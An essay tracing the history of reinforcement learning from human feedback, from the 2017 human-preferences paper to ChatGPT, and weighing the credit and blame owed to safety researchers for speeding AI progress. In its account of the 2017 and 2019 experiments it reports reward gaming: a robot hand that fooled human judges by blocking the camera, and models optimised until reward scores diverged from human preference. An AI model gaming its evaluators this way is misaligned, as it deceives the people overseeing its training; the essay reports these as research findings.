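# Credit and blame for alignment research: the argument over RLHF and ChatGPT

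## From the 2017 human-preferences paper to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about AI safety showed that the method was practical. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. People who share the researchers' worry have since argued about whether this safety work hastened dangerous AI, and how much blame or credit the researchers deserve.

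*Alignment research* is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, and *capabilities research* is meant to make them more able or more useful. One piece of work can serve both purposes, since a chatbot that does what its users intend is also a better product. Better products attract money, which pays for larger models. When alignment research changes the speed of AI progress, by this route or another, the change is a *spillover*. Critics of the RLHF work hold that its spillover was large and harmful.

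### How RLHF works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward. In a video game, the rule can use the score. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a good summary or a helpful answer, although most people can tell which of two is better when they see them side by side. Having people judge every attempt would cost far too much, because these systems can need thousands of hours of trial and error. RLHF instead trains a second model, the *reward model*, on a modest number of human judgements and uses its scores as the reward.

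With a language model, engineers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which contractors write good answers to a set of prompts and engineers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. Researchers ask for comparisons because people compare answers more consistently than they score them out of ten.

The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts it to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average over the comparisons. For one comparison, in which a person preferred answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂, the loss is

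$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this form in slightly different notation. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two scores becomes a prediction of how likely a person is to prefer the first answer. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. If the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, the predicted probability is about 73 percent. The loss is then about 0.31 if the person did prefer the first answer and about 1.31 if they preferred the second. Training adjusts the two scores to better match the person's preference.

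The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (in most of this work, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Engineers also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of text. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising lightly against their reward model produced summaries people liked more. With further optimisation, the predicted scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

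### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which started this line of work, trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the score. It did not involve language. From time to time, a contractor watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to mark the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the system kept practising, using the model's latest estimates of reward. Because the researchers knew the true scores, they could check how much performance the system lost by learning from people.

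On the eight robot tasks, systems trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, the systems did slightly better than those trained on the true reward itself. The researchers attributed this to the learned reward giving credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. On one task, with a four-legged robot, human feedback worked better than the program's because the researchers had asked the human judges to favour a robot that stood upright.

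The method had more trouble with Atari games. Contractors supplied 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and the results ranged from better than training on the game's score to failure. In Enduro, a driving game, labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the system outperformed one trained on the actual score. In Q*bert it never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. *Learning through human feedback* (2017), by the paper's three DeepMind authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, says more bluntly than the paper that the system failed to work at all in Q*bert and Breakout.

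Games with known scores served only to check the method, which was meant for goals that nobody can easily write down. To demonstrate it on such a goal, the team trained a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward rule for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting robot flipped less elegantly.

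These results are thin by the usual standards. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers did some of the labelling themselves, including all of it for the backflip. But they had a fairly modest point to establish, that the method was affordable, and the figures on that are convincing. An Atari run cost about 25 dollars in computing and about 36 dollars in labour at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues did not present the basic idea as new. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and others on much smaller problems, and that their own contribution was to scale it up.

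The experiments also produced failures of a kind safety researchers had predicted. A robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judge to be grasping it. When human feedback stopped early in training, a Pong-playing agent learned to knock the ball back and forth indefinitely.

### Christiano's reasons

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, explained his reasons for the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), an essay published two months after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that he had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it towards actions that rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this approach to run into problems, perhaps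 fatal ones, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone to correct.

In his account, few people were working on those problems because most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study its failures in practice and use it in two more ambitious methods, which also need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements. In *iterated amplification*, a person works on a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, and the next model learns to do alone what that team did together. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them.

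He also thinks speculative arguments that RLHF will break down persuade few people until someone has built it, and that a field that avoids every problem whose solution would make AI more useful will lack engineering experience when it needs it.

The essay was written under criticism, several years after the decisions it describes, so it calls for some caution, but sources from the time support much of it. The introduction to the 2017 paper ties the work to concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. OpenAI announced the paper as a step towards safe AI, called it representative of its safety team's work, and invited readers to join the team. Two years later, the team's first language-model paper named amplification and debate as where the research was heading. The stated purpose therefore predates the controversy. Whether that purpose kept guiding the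 work as it moved towards products is harder to establish.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to move to language almost immediately. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, a language-model researcher at OpenAI, but language models were then too weak for it to look promising. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to do it. In 2018 Irving started a larger team.

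That team's first result, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019), applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Teaching the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style took only 5,000 comparisons, and judges preferred its text to the original model's in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, probably because copying is an easy way to be accurate and the hurried labellers were checking for accuracy. A coding error also flipped the sign of the reward during one overnight run. The model ended up writing almost entirely sexually explicit text, because the instructions told labellers to rate such text very low.

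Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In September 2020 Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models, about 65,000 comparisons and much closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Christiano later wrote that this follow-up polished the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that work. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over from him.

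Two projects then brought the method close to a general assistant. In December 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues published *WebGPT*, in which they trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. Judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. That model did not use reinforcement learning. Instead, it wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model chose one.

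InstructGPT followed in March 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the whole procedure to GPT-3, using about 40 contractors and prompts mostly from OpenAI's own customers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's by a wide margin. The paper describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, led by Lowe and Leike. It discusses alignment from the first paragraph on, but in training the team put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, and left the harder trade-offs for later.

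ChatGPT came out eight months after that, as a free research preview. OpenAI called it a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Trainers also ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI fine-tuned a model from its GPT-3.5 series with PPO. ChatGPT drew on the web-browsing project as well. Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, reports in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of this period, that a member of the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".

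### Who had safety motives

The evidence for Christiano is as strong as this kind of evidence can be, since he wrote publicly on the subject from 2015 onwards. Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg presented the 2017 work as part of DeepMind's technical safety research. Irving wanted to use RLHF as a step towards debate, a proposed alignment method.

Dario Amodei is a more complicated case. He was Christiano's manager in 2017 and talked him out of using artificial feedback for the first project. He had been lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped establish practical safety research on machine learning. He also led the effort to scale up GPT-3. According to Ngo, Amodei defended the scaling partly by arguing that better safety research required stronger models, and told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model that could have a meaningful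 conversation about human values. If he was sincere, he saw much capabilities research as preparation for alignment research.

John Schulman matters most for the last part of this history, since by Christiano's account his team built ChatGPT. He co-authored *Concrete Problems*, but his main field was reinforcement learning, and PPO is largely his work. Ngo remembers him presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, on the reasoning that a model able to look things up would be more honest. The WebGPT paper discusses truthfulness at length, and its acknowledgements thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project and Amodei for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy. People who know Schulman still disagree about his motives. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, counts him among the safety-motivated, while Christiano replies that Schulman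 wants to make useful things. His motives bear on whether he is an example of someone outside the safety camp who would have built the same thing anyway.

For nearly everyone else, there is almost no record of their motives. InstructGPT has twenty authors. A team's name shows how OpenAI classified the project, but it is weak evidence of why any particular engineer joined. Ngo, who was at the company, does not clearly recall whether or how the ChatGPT team justified the launch on safety grounds.

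Ngo does not think that sincerity would settle much anyway. He argues that a far-sighted person trying only to maximise capabilities would have done very little differently from the RLHF papers on language models, and he concludes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Ziegler and colleagues lend this some support by calling their own work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". But Christiano's plan was to make the basic technique work before going beyond it, so one would expect the same shared method from his plan, at least in its early stages, and the papers are not evidence for one reading over the other. Christiano rejects any automatic link between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and says that each piece of research needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

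### Three questions in the dispute

Motives aside, Christiano and his critics disagree about what the work did to the world, and here three questions tend to run together.

One disputed question is whether other people would have developed RLHF. Christiano says someone would have done it sooner or later. Habryka answers that when ChatGPT came out, no other lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he excludes because much of its staff came from OpenAI.

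Christiano and Habryka also disagree about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thinks a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect on the public, while Habryka attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Estimates of how much different parts of this story have brought forward the arrival of powerful AI range from a few days to a few months.

Whether ChatGPT depended on RLHF, whether another laboratory would soon have built RLHF anyway, and how much ChatGPT's launch changed the arrival date of powerful AI are separate questions. ChatGPT may have depended on RLHF even if another laboratory would have supplied it within a year. Alternatively, nobody else might have built RLHF for a long time, but it may have made little difference because supervised fine-tuning would have produced a chatbot about as popular. Even if a critic is right that ChatGPT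 needed RLHF and that nobody else would have built it soon, the launch may have moved the arrival of powerful AI by only a week.

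## The same discount for credit and blame

When Christiano says that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later, he is comparing the actual world with one in which he and his colleagues worked on something else. The difference between those worlds is the *counterfactual impact* of their work. It depends heavily on *replaceability*, or how likely others were to do the same work, and how soon. If others would certainly have developed RLHF at the same time, the researchers' counterfactual impact is zero, even if RLHF had large effects.

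This is a good defence against blame, but if the acceleration would have happened anyway, then it seems that whatever RLHF has done for safety would have happened anyway too. The *symmetry claim* is the general rule that replaceability reduces the credit for a piece of work by as much as it reduces the blame.

### The formula

Let *B* be the good that RLHF does and *H* the harm, each measured against a world that never gets RLHF. Let *p* be the probability that others would have produced the same thing at the same time. Because the safety researchers did the work, the world receives *B* − *H*. Had they not done it, the world would still have received *B* − *H* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, which averages out at *p*(*B* − *H*). The net impact of their work is the difference:

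$$(B - H) - p(B - H) = (1 - p)(B - H)$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so 1 − *p* is never negative. Replaceability can therefore reduce the net impact, to zero when *p* = 1, but it cannot change its sign. If RLHF does more harm than good, the people who developed it had a harmful effect or at best none.

Suppose that *B* is 10 and *H* is 12, in arbitrary units, and *p* is 0.8. The net impact is 0.2 × (10 − 12), or −0.4. If one of the developers discounts the harm because others would probably have caused it anyway, but counts the whole benefit, the result is 10 − 0.2 × 12, or +7.6, and a slightly harmful project looks very good. A hostile critic who makes the opposite mistake and discounts only the benefit gets 0.2 × 10 − 12, or −10.

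| Chance *p* that others would have done it | Both discounted | Only the harm discounted | Only the benefit discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | +0.4 | −4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +4 | −7 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | +7.6 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | +10 | −12 |

The one-sided sums are most wrong when *p* is 1. The work then made no difference, yet its author can claim 10 units of good and its critic can allege 12 of harm. Discounting only the harm also makes a harmful project look beneficial once *p* exceeds 1 − *B*/*H*, which is only one in six in this example. Most people in a busy field could honestly say that the chance of someone else having done their work is higher than that.

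### What the formula assumes

Applying the same discount to both makes sense only if credit and blame depend on counterfactual impact. Someone who thinks people are responsible for what they did, even if others would have done it anyway, would not use *p* to discount either.

The replacement also has to bring as much benefit and as much harm as the original. If a commercial laboratory would have built something equally profitable but less useful for alignment, a single *p* cannot discount both the benefit and the harm.

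A more realistic assumption is that others were bound to develop RLHF, but *D* years later. If the benefit builds up at a steady rate of *b* a year and the harm at *h* a year, the early work adds (*b* − *h*)*D*. The sign depends only on whether *b* is larger than *h*, so a delay does not break the symmetry by itself. The symmetry breaks if the early years' benefit to safety is greater than the harm from acceleration, or the other way round. Christiano believes the benefit was greater.

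Finally, the formula leaves out what the researchers would otherwise have done. They would have spent those years on something else, and the people who replaced them on RLHF would have had less time for their own projects. When *p* is close to 1, these side effects can easily matter more than RLHF itself. In one online discussion, a commenter agreed, as a general heuristic, that safety researchers might do better to leave RLHF to capabilities researchers and take up neglected approaches. The commenter made an exception for versions of RLHF that capabilities researchers would be unlikely to try, such as attempts to get a reward model's error rate extremely low. In the formula, those versions have a lower *p*.

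### Claims of credit and blame in public

The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) lists RLHF among the achievements of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Alexander describes the technique as "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT". A critic could quote the same words to blame the movement for ChatGPT.

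Alexander counts something as the movement's accomplishment if the movement funded it or did the work, and he admits to lumping effective altruists together with neighbouring groups that worry about AI. A footnote in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* explains why he includes RLHF. OpenAI's safety team wrote the original paper, he says, and at least two of its six authors, including Christiano, call themselves effective altruists. He adds that volunteers from these communities supplied some of the original human feedback, although most of it came from contractors.

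Under this rule, nobody has to ask who else might have developed RLHF. Alexander does halve one of his other figures. The campaigns he cites persuaded farms to move about 800 million chickens out of cages, but he claims only 400 million because some of the organisations involved had no connection with effective altruism. This divides the credit among the groups that took part, but doesn't account for what would have happened if effective altruists had not taken part.

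In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Alexander's essay, a commenter called elifland objected to the RLHF entry on other grounds. elifland wrote that the entry was controversial among people who work on AI safety and that RLHF was potentially net negative. The commenter also complained that the AI part of the list made little attempt to compare the size of the achievements with one another or with possible harms. This objection concerns *B* − *H*, and it would stand even if nobody else could have developed RLHF.

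Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the case for blame in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), where he calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He writes that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people could easily get to do terrible things, AI would still be getting minor mentions on the inside pages of newspapers. He compares alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the controls help make the weapon possible. Nielsen admires the integrity of Christiano's essay but thinks Christiano only partly faces up to how much alignment work will hasten dangerous systems.

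Nielsen says he is torn, and he does not conclude that people should give up such work. He describes an "alignment dilemma" in which practical alignment work may be necessary for humanity to have a chance of building safe systems, but may also speed up a bad outcome while barely improving the odds of a good one. He later argues in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) that much alignment work, though well intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

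Nielsen's comparison between ChatGPT and a chatbot like Tay is a reasonable way to think about *H*, the harm that comes from having the technique at all. To estimate the harm that Christiano and his colleagues did, he would have to multiply *H* by 1 − *p* to account for replaceability. He doesn't do this, and Alexander doesn't do it for the benefit, *B*, so each is at least consistent. But anyone who accepts Alexander's entry at face value and then answers Nielsen by saying that RLHF was inevitable has discounted the harm but not the benefit.

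### Neutral or harmful

Christiano answered a short version of this objection in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His essay argues that RLHF was becoming increasingly *overdetermined*, meaning that it had several causes, each enough to bring it about. A commenter replied that the work did no good whether or not this was true. If it was true, the work was neutral, because people would have done RLHF even if nobody had wanted it for alignment. If it was false, the work was harmful because of its spillover.

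Christiano answered the charge of neutrality by saying that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. He said the commenter's reasoning would also imply that scaling up language models had no effect on the arrival of powerful AI, because companies would have done that anyway too. He thinks most work in science and engineering affects the world mainly by making things happen earlier.

He is right that "sooner or later" does not mean *p* = 1. The work was neutral only if others would have produced the same thing at the same time, and he never said they would. But people who worry about AI tend to count the early scaling of language models as a harm, and if bringing that forward counts against those who did it, so does bringing RLHF forward. His answer therefore restores some credit for RLHF, but also some of the blame that "someone would have done it" had removed. To keep the credit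 without the blame, he needs a reason to think that having RLHF earlier did more for safety than for acceleration. His reason is that his team did the work before RLHF was "a big deal commercially", so it gave alignment researchers a head start when there was little business to speed up.

The commenter also concluded that the work was harmful if nobody else would have done it, but this skips a step. Setting *p* to 0 leaves *B* − *H*, and a harmful spillover means that *H* is larger than zero, not necessarily that it is larger than *B*. Christiano replied that you have to weigh the negative effect against the positive ones, and that most things have some negative effects, including LessWrong, where they were arguing. That is correct, but it doesn't show whether *B* is larger than *H*.

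The commenter may have had a better argument in mind. The same comment complains that people like Christiano were not trying to make progress on alignment's core problems. If that is true, and RLHF did nothing that matters for alignment, then *B* is zero and the net impact is −(1 − *p*)*H*, which is neutral if *p* is 1 and harmful if *p* is any smaller. In that case the dilemma is valid. Christiano called the commenter's view of what is core "totally unjustified", but his essay accepts that if the whole approach to alignment were impractical, that would be a pretty powerful argument against RLHF, largely because most of its benefits would not be real. So he and the commenter agree on the arithmetic but disagree about *B*, which an estimate of *p* cannot settle.

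The commenter also said that progress on capabilities is far easier than progress on alignment. Christiano called this irrelevant, because he was estimating how much alignment researchers add to AI progress relative to capabilities researchers, and if progress is easy, both groups make more of it. It is irrelevant to that estimate, but it does bear on whether *H* exceeds *B*. If an hour's work on a method like RLHF tends to yield a lot of capability and little alignment, that is a reason to expect net harm, whatever the method's share of total progress.

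### Did the argument change after ChatGPT?

Oliver Habryka accuses the defenders of RLHF of changing their story. In the two years before Christiano's essay, he says, he often argued that RLHF was removing obstacles to selling language models. As he remembers it, the people who disagreed claimed that their work plausibly or even probably would not happen without them, not that others would do it anyway. If he is right, some people assumed a low *p* while RLHF looked like an achievement, and the defence relied on a high one once RLHF had helped set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

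Habryka had a few of these conversations with Christiano himself. He recalls a different claim from them, that RLHF was quite unlikely to have as large an effect as it later had through ChatGPT. He added that he might be misremembering the details and that it might be worth checking, since some of the exchanges took place online.

Christiano replied that his position had not changed and that he had definitely never thought RLHF wouldn't happen. He said one benefit of doing it early was that the field would adopt a clean, flexible method instead of a hackier one. He thinks that if the world had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that hackier alternatives worked just as well.

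Both accounts could be true. Someone who tells a sceptic that a piece of work "would otherwise not happen" may only mean that nobody else will do it in the next few years, and Christiano denies only that he thought nobody would ever do it. Habryka's wider charge concerns people he does not name and rests on a memory he qualifies, so it is poor evidence against any particular researcher. But the temptation he describes is real. The value of *p* is a guess about what would happen without the work, which nobody will ever observe, and the same person may have to make that guess twice, first to justify a project and later to excuse it.

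Habryka remembers Christiano arguing that if RLHF were holding back commercial products, capabilities researchers would already be working on it, and since they were not, it probably wasn't. This argument links *p* to *H*. If RLHF is worth a lot to companies, they will develop it themselves and *p* is high. If it is worth little to them, *p* may be low, but RLHF also doesn't speed up much, so *H* is low. The expected harm, (1 − *p*)*H*, is small in both cases, whereas a method that is useful for alignment but has little commercial value keeps its benefit. Someone who reasons this way therefore has grounds for treating *B* and *H* differently. The weak point is the assumption that companies notice what is valuable to them, and Habryka thinks ChatGPT showed that they had not.

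### The argument in 2026

The dispute came up again under Ngo's *What just happened?*, this time about capabilities work in general. One commenter wrote that more capable AI may be the most likely path to safety, because nobody can uninvent the technology. Another answered that people can conclude that speeding everything up makes it safer only through "a kind of accounting fraud", by counting the good effects of their actions as counterfactual but not the bad ones. Someone replied that this was ungenerous and that counterfactual accounting "cuts both ways", adding that even a laboratory that refused to race commercially would have to keep up with the frontier to have much effect on safety.

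The accusation of fraud describes exactly the error that turns −0.4 into +7.6. But the word "only" is too strong, since someone can apply the same discount to both sides and still think that faster is safer. Christiano makes an argument of this kind in his essay, where he warns of an *overhang*, unused potential for progress that people could later take up quickly. He argues that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. Ngo thinks people have used overhangs to justify speeding up almost anything, and he may well be right, but Christiano's argument is about the size of *H* and does not use *p*. The reply to the accusation endorses symmetry but then changes the subject, arguing that a laboratory cannot have the safety benefit without frontier capabilities. If so, *B* and *H* occur together,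 but that does not show which is larger.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, pressed Ngo on that comparison. He accepted many of Ngo's examples of alignment research making AI more commercially valuable. He thinks some of this is inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, so he considers a finding that the work sped things up far from decisive. He thought Ngo had not carefully accounted for the benefits, which Ngo seemed to assume were close to zero. Those benefits are *B*, the quantity also missing from the exchange between Christiano and the anonymous commenter three years earlier.

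Ngo replied that such an account would require judging counterfactuals that he does not think anyone can judge reliably. He agreed that many things have gone much better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. This reduces the credit for the benefits, which raises the question of how much of the acceleration would also have happened anyway. Ngo accepts that some of it would have. He rejects the journalist Karen Hao's view that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks she underrates the steady fall in the cost of computing.

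Ngo then proposed that the alignment community treat appeals to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by being willing to criticise their employer. The person he was talking to agreed that such reasoning is hard and that rationalisation is probably not rare, but saw no great alternative and feared that a strict norm would rule out too many good plans. Ngo's norm would also constrain critics, because nobody can say that RLHF did net harm without some estimate of what would otherwise have happened. Ngo seems content with that. He objects to the quality of the reasoning, and says he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world.

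In practice, people seldom give credit according to counterfactual impact. Jan Kulveit, who works with the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, gave an example in the same comments. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them a scratchpad to think in. They wrote nothing about these ideas because publishing them would have advanced capabilities. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and Kulveit concluded that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". If *H* is larger than *B*, holding back does good and should earn some credit. That credit should be modest, because Kulveit himself calls the ideas clear and low-hanging, which suggests that others were likely to find them soon. Replaceability reduces the credit for restraint just as it reduces the blame for going ahead.

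A commenter in a separate discussion applied the idea of symmetry not to a single method but to capacity-building as a whole, which means recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks. The charge was that capacity-building had helped bring the leading AI companies into existence sooner. The commenter argued that anyone who blames it for that should also credit it with the broader movement concerned with catastrophic risks, without which the world would probably be worse off. It seems right that a critic who counts harms as indirect as these must also count equally indirect benefits. But this only settles what belongs in *B* and what belongs in *H*. The commenter calls the view that the good outweighs the harm an "intuition", and the argument doesn't address whether the companies were easier or harder to replace than the movement.

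## Whether other researchers would have developed RLHF

The historical record gives some evidence about *p*, the chance that others would have produced RLHF at the same time. Other people worked on the same idea before 2017 and alongside the safety researchers afterwards. Once OpenAI had published the method, other laboratories had years to adopt it. University researchers had the idea early and came very close to matching OpenAI's first results on language. There is much less evidence that anyone outside the safety researchers' circle was about to turn the method into a general assistant.

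### Learning from human judgements before 2017

In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals, which gave it what was effectively a reward model, and chose the move with the highest predicted approval. But it chose moves only for their immediate approval, so the trainer had to take each move's later effects into account. Christiano and colleagues also point out that TAMER's problems were much simpler than theirs, and that a program could learn to solve them fairly quickly.

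Around 2012, several groups began using comparisons. In *APRIL*, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag (2012) had an expert judge whether a system's latest behaviour was better than its best so far, and the system learned from the answer. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), set out a formal framework. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) asked for preferences between pairs of short clips, a procedure the 2017 team followed closely.

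None of these methods could have learned Atari games from the screen. Akrour's team assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features, and its hardest continuous problems had four degrees of freedom. Wilson's team tested its method on answers from a simulated person. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks, which didn't need hand-picked features. They trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and collected comparisons from real contractors. They also asked people to compare short clips instead of the whole runs that Akrour's team had used, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

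By 2015 other people could have combined these ideas with deep learning, since DeepMind had published its Atari-playing system and John Schulman had published the algorithm that the 2017 team later used for its robots. Nobody did for about two years, so the step was less obvious than it now looks. Still, without the 2017 team, someone else would probably have taken it soon. In September 2017, three months after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, Garrett Warnell and colleagues, including Stone, published *Deep TAMER*, a neural-network version of the 2009 method. With fifteen minutes of human feedback, it learned to play Atari Bowling better than people do. This work was probably already under way when the OpenAI and DeepMind paper appeared, because three months is very little time to start and finish such a project.

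*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, a July 2017 paper by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley, looks like an even closer match. The researchers showed people two ways of driving a simulated car, asked which they preferred, and chose each question to be as informative as possible. They still relied on hand-picked features. They are also a poor example of outsiders, because one of them, Anca Dragan, was an investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell had founded the year before to work on AI safety.

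### Parallel work on language

Machine translation researchers were developing similar methods. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber (2017) used reinforcement learning to improve a translation system. A program scored each translation against a reference, then distorted the score to imitate the inconsistency of human raters. They did not collect ratings from people or train a reward model, which can generalise from a small number of human judgements.

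A year later, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler applied RLHF to language. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they collected human judgements of 800 translations, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. The system gained more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. This was more than a year before Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-2. Kreutzer's team also tried both comparisons and five-point ratings, and found the ratings easier to learn from. If RLHF had spread from translation research, companies might now be collecting ratings instead of comparisons.

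Ziegler and colleagues also borrowed from outside. Their penalty for moving too far from the original model came from work by Natasha Jaques, who had used such penalties in music and text generators. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on signals such as the sentiment of users' replies and the length of conversations. They hand-wrote the rules for turning these signals into a reward.

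The nearest duplicate, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, appeared in September 2019. Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summarising system. People rated its summaries above those of systems trained in the usual ways. The paper went online about two weeks before Ziegler and colleagues posted theirs, which also dealt with summaries.

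If RLHF means training a language system against a learned model of human judgements, then OpenAI was not the first to do it, and *p* for that achievement was close to 1. But work published from 2018 onwards could draw on the 2017 paper, so it cannot show what would have happened without that paper. The translation researchers are the best evidence of independent development, because Riezler's group had begun training translation systems on weak feedback before 2017. However, these university teams worked with small models built for a single task. None of them had GPT-3, a staff of contractors or customers' prompts, and InstructGPT needed all three.

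### John Schulman as the replacement

Christiano thinks companies would have developed RLHF later, "when it mattered", because language models were becoming products and people would want them to follow instructions. The work was also getting easier, because stronger models need fewer human judgements. He and his colleagues had discussed at the time the possibility that a model would eventually predict what people would say without any new data.

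Christiano's main example is Schulman, the reinforcement-learning specialist behind ChatGPT. He says Schulman moved to language models because GPT-3 was doing so much better than other kinds of model, and would have moved even if RLHF had not existed. He also thinks that he and Schulman have similar taste in research, so Schulman would have built RLHF or something just as good.

An expert in reinforcement learning who started working on GPT-3 in 2020 would plausibly have tried human feedback soon afterwards. Schulman's career can't confirm this, because by the time he turned to language models, his company had published two papers on RLHF for language, and its staff had built the software and learned how to manage the labellers. The phrase "something just as good" also weakens the claim, since it allows for a different method that would have served the same purpose. If such a method was available,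 ChatGPT would have been harder to prevent, but that wouldn't show RLHF was inevitable.

Habryka counts Schulman among the people motivated by safety. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guesses that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial products, but Christiano doubts it.

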